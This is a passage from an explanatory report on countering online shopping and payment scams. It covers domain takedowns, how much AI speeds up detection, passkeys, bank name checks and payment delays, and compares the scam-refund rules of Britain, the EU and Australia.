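If the host deletes a scam's pages, the criminal can point the same domain at another host. Having the registrar suspend the domain prevents this and disables the address given in every advert and message. But a registrar shouldn't suspend the domain of an honest business whose website a phisher has broken into. In that case, the host or the owner has to remove the fraudulent page and fix the weakness that let the phisher in.

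When a scam site imitates a brand, that brand usually pays for the investigation, through its own staff or a company like Bolster. Hosts and registrars pay to review reports. A fake shop with an invented name may have no brand looking for it, so shoppers depend on police, volunteers and complaints from other victims.

Akamai advises companies to preserve logs and evidence that courts can accept, because deleting a scam page can also destroy the traces police may need to find its owner.

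### Going after what the sites share

BogusBazaar processed about $670 in orders per domain. If a takedown halved a shop's life and cost it $335 in orders, an operator who still had the kit, payment account and advertising account could recover most of that by buying a new domain for $10.

Losing the shared systems would disrupt the group much more than losing individual shops. Shutting down the one server that collected card details for GorgonAgora could interrupt every shop in the network, while removing the shops one by one would take thousands of reports. Closing the payment and advertising accounts could be even more disruptive, because replacing them often requires a new identity and another review.

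But these systems are harder to reach. The server may be in a country whose police don't cooperate, or with a host that ignores complaints. Operators can also keep backups. Investigators need strong evidence because legitimate sites can share an IP address with fraudulent ones.

The published investigations show how concentrated these networks were, but not how long they would take to recover from losing a server. The most useful way to compare kinds of action against a network would be to count its new victims in the month after each one. A count of removed domains can make a takedown campaign look successful even when the scammers keep earning as much as before.

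### How much AI speeds up the defence

AI could plausibly make finding shared infrastructure much faster, since software can compare the code of 1,000 shops far more quickly than a person can. Akamai claims that AI cuts investigations from days to less than an hour, but the claim as Muncaster quotes it doesn't include the number of investigations, how Akamai chose them or how many mistakes the software made.

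Speeding up the investigation shortens only part of a takedown, because the host also needs time to act. If investigators need two days and the host needs three, cutting the investigation to an hour reduces the total from five days to just over three. AI could save more time if it also sends clearer reports that hosts can check quickly.

Akamai advertises automated takedowns with "99.99% accuracy" without explaining how it measured this. If the figure means that only one takedown in 10,000 removes a legitimate site, it is impressive. If it means that the software labels 99.99% of all sites correctly, there could be many more false alarms. Suppose the software scans ten million sites, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. It would catch almost all of those but also flag about 1,000 legitimate sites, or roughly one in eleven of the sites it flags. Human review before each takedown would catch many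 of these errors but use up some of the time saved by automation.

Independent evidence on automated detection is mixed. The commercial email filters that Czybik and colleagues tested missed almost every phishing email. British banks have had better results with automated payment monitoring, although they introduced it alongside specialist staff and other controls. Neither result covers Akamai's product or shows how much of the benefit comes from AI rather than ordinary software.

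### Passkeys and other strong logins

Passkeys protect an account even if its owner believes a phishing page is real. When someone creates a passkey, their device makes two linked cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in their password manager. At each login, the website sends a random number and the device signs it with the private key, usually after a fingerprint or PIN check.

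The browser allows a passkey to work only on the domain it belongs to, so the passkey won't work on a look-alike domain even if a person doesn't notice the extra letter. The phishing page gets no password to steal, and it can't pass on a signature as it could a code from a text message. Credential stuffing doesn't work either, because every website has its own keys.

Google said in 2018 that there had been no confirmed takeovers of its 85,000-plus employees' work accounts since it began requiring physical security keys, which use the same kind of domain check. This is encouraging, although a company can control its staff's logins more tightly than a shop can control its customers'.

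Websites pay to add passkeys and to help customers who lose their devices. Criminals look for ways around passkeys. If a site still accepts passwords, they can use a phishing page to tell users that their passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead. They can also attack account recovery, or use malware to steal the token that keeps a user logged in.

None of this stops a fake shop, where customers can order without logging in to anything or by creating a new account. In an investment scam, the victim may log in to their real bank with a passkey and then send the money themselves. The passkey confirms who is paying, but it doesn't show whether someone has lied to them about what the payment is for.

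### Slowing the payment and checking the name

When a victim decides to pay, the bank is often the last company that can intervene. Banks look for signs of a scam, such as a large transfer to a new recipient, then warn the customer, ask questions or hold the payment. The receiving bank can also watch for accounts used by money mules. This monitoring costs banks money and sometimes delays legitimate payments.

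A name check compares the recipient's name with the name on the account. It can expose a fraudster who claims a personal account belongs to a bank or a well-known shop. Euro-area banks have had to offer the check for euro transfers since October 2025. The Portuguese central bank's version had checked 404 million payments after twelve months, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). That figure measures how much the check is used, not how much fraud it prevented. A scammer can get past the check by giving the money mule's real name and inventing a reason for the victim to pay that person. The check also doesn't apply to card payments at a fake checkout.

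Delays give victims time to think or talk to someone. Under planned EU rules, a customer who raises their payment limit by app or phone will wait four hours by default before the new limit applies. Customers can turn the delay off, but that will also take four hours, so a scammer on the phone can't get around it immediately by telling them to do so. Scammers may respond by asking for several payments below the limit or by keeping the victim talking for longer.

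### Britain's refund rules

Britain has gone further by making banks refund many victims of authorised fraud, also known as authorised push payment (APP) scams. Since October 2024, the victim's bank and the receiving bank have each paid half. Refunds are compulsory up to £85,000, but banks can deduct up to £100 from each claim, which could wipe out the refund for a small fake-shop order.

Making receiving banks share the cost of reimbursing victims gives them a reason to find mule accounts. Before the rules required this, a bank could usually let a scammer receive money without having to pay the victim back.

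Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams was about 21% lower in the first year of the Payment Systems Regulator's rules than in 2023, or £73 million a year less. The regulator commissioned the evaluation. The estimate adjusts for the summer peak in scams and counts them by when they happened rather than when the victim complained.

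Every bank came under the rules at once, so Frontier had no control group and instead looked at which banks improved most. The five banks that had received the most scam money as a share of their total payments cut that share by 52–94%. The five with the lowest shares cut theirs by at most 23%. This is consistent with banks responding to the threat of larger bills. But unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

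Criminals appear to have adapted. Losses from international transfers, which the rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, also outside the rules, grew from around £59 million to £153 million, though they had started rising before the rules took effect. Domestic scam payments became more frequent again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in lower-value types such as purchase scams, which are the closest match to the fake shops in Akamai's report.

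The rules cost banks an extra £44–56 million a year, not counting refunds. After subtracting this cost, Frontier calculates a net benefit of £17–29 million. If the entire £39 million rise in international losses came from criminals avoiding the rules, the rules would produce a net loss of £10–22 million. That is a worst case, because some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Frontier also thinks that domestic scams would have increased without the rules, which would make the true benefit larger.

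Victims recovered 65% of their authorised push payment (APP) losses after the change, up from 54%. The regulator's figure since the rules began is 88%, according to Plenitude Consulting. It is higher because it excludes payments the rules don't cover. The Paypers (2026) reports that banks closed about 82% of claims within five business days. A victim's chances of a refund still depend on their bank. Frontier found refund rates from 21% to 94%, though part of that range reflects differences in how banks recorded scams.

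Little evidence so far supports critics' worry that compulsory refunds will lead people to be careless or make false claims. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer had committed the fraud. These figures could miss some cases, as banks told Frontier that carelessness was hard to prove. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rules in early 2025, so most people had no reason to rely on them.

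The fall in losses may not last. UK Finance's authorised fraud total rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. Some of that total may come from investment scams that happened much earlier, because victims can take 18 months to report them. Plenitude Consulting reports that banks also refunded a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Old scams can explain only part of that record, since the refund figures exclude payments made before October 2024.

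### What the EU and Australia have agreed

The EU's new refund rule is narrower than Britain's. It covers people who paid a fraudster who posed as their bank, using what looked like the bank's phone number, email or other channel. The victim must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and must justify any claim that the customer was grossly negligent.

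Someone who paid a fake shop, a fake investment adviser or a stranger posing as a relative wouldn't qualify.

The rule isn't law yet. EU governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and name checks will extend to more transfers after 27 months (Arthur Cox, 2026). If it entered into force in February 2027, the refunds would start in November 2028.

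The EU also wants platforms to share the cost. Banks that refund victims will be able to reclaim the money from platforms that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, told Finextra that this sides with big banks and makes it easier for fraudsters to exploit consumers. The rule may rarely apply to fake-shop adverts, because banks won't have to refund most of those purchases.

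British banks have also pressed the regulator to reconsider who pays. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) notes that a fair split is hard to calculate because enabling a fraud is different from carrying it out. British platforms' duties on fraudulent adverts may not apply until 2027. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, which could at least show where the problem is largest.

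Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. According to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, most of the duties start on 31 March 2027, and the government is still writing the detailed codes. Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and a right for victims to sue. The draft rules would also require refunds of verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. If the refund rule survives, it could help fake-shop customers more than the EU's rule, since most of these customers lose far less than A$3,000.

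| | Britain | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since October 2024 | Awaiting Parliament's final vote | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| Who pays | Both banks, half each | The victim's bank, which may reclaim the money from a platform | Companies that breach their duties; automatic small refunds proposed |
| Main gap | Card, international and cryptocurrency-exchange payments | Most scams other than bank impersonation | Detailed codes unfinished |

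Critics doubt that Australia's system will work well for victims. NICE Actimize's *Australia’s New Scam Framework* (2026) warns that companies could do the minimum and still claim to comply. It quotes the Consumer Action Law Centre, which calls the proposed multi-company complaints process "unworkable". A victim who saw an advert on a social network, received a call and then made a transfer might have to work out which company failed.

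Australian banks already face some pressure under existing law. The financial regulator, ASIC, won a A$35 million penalty against one bank for failings in scam prevention, according to Financier Worldwide's *Australia’s world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*. It won't be clear until well after March 2027 whether the new framework reduces losses. Losses from investment scams will take longest to show up because victims are often slow to realise they have been scammed.
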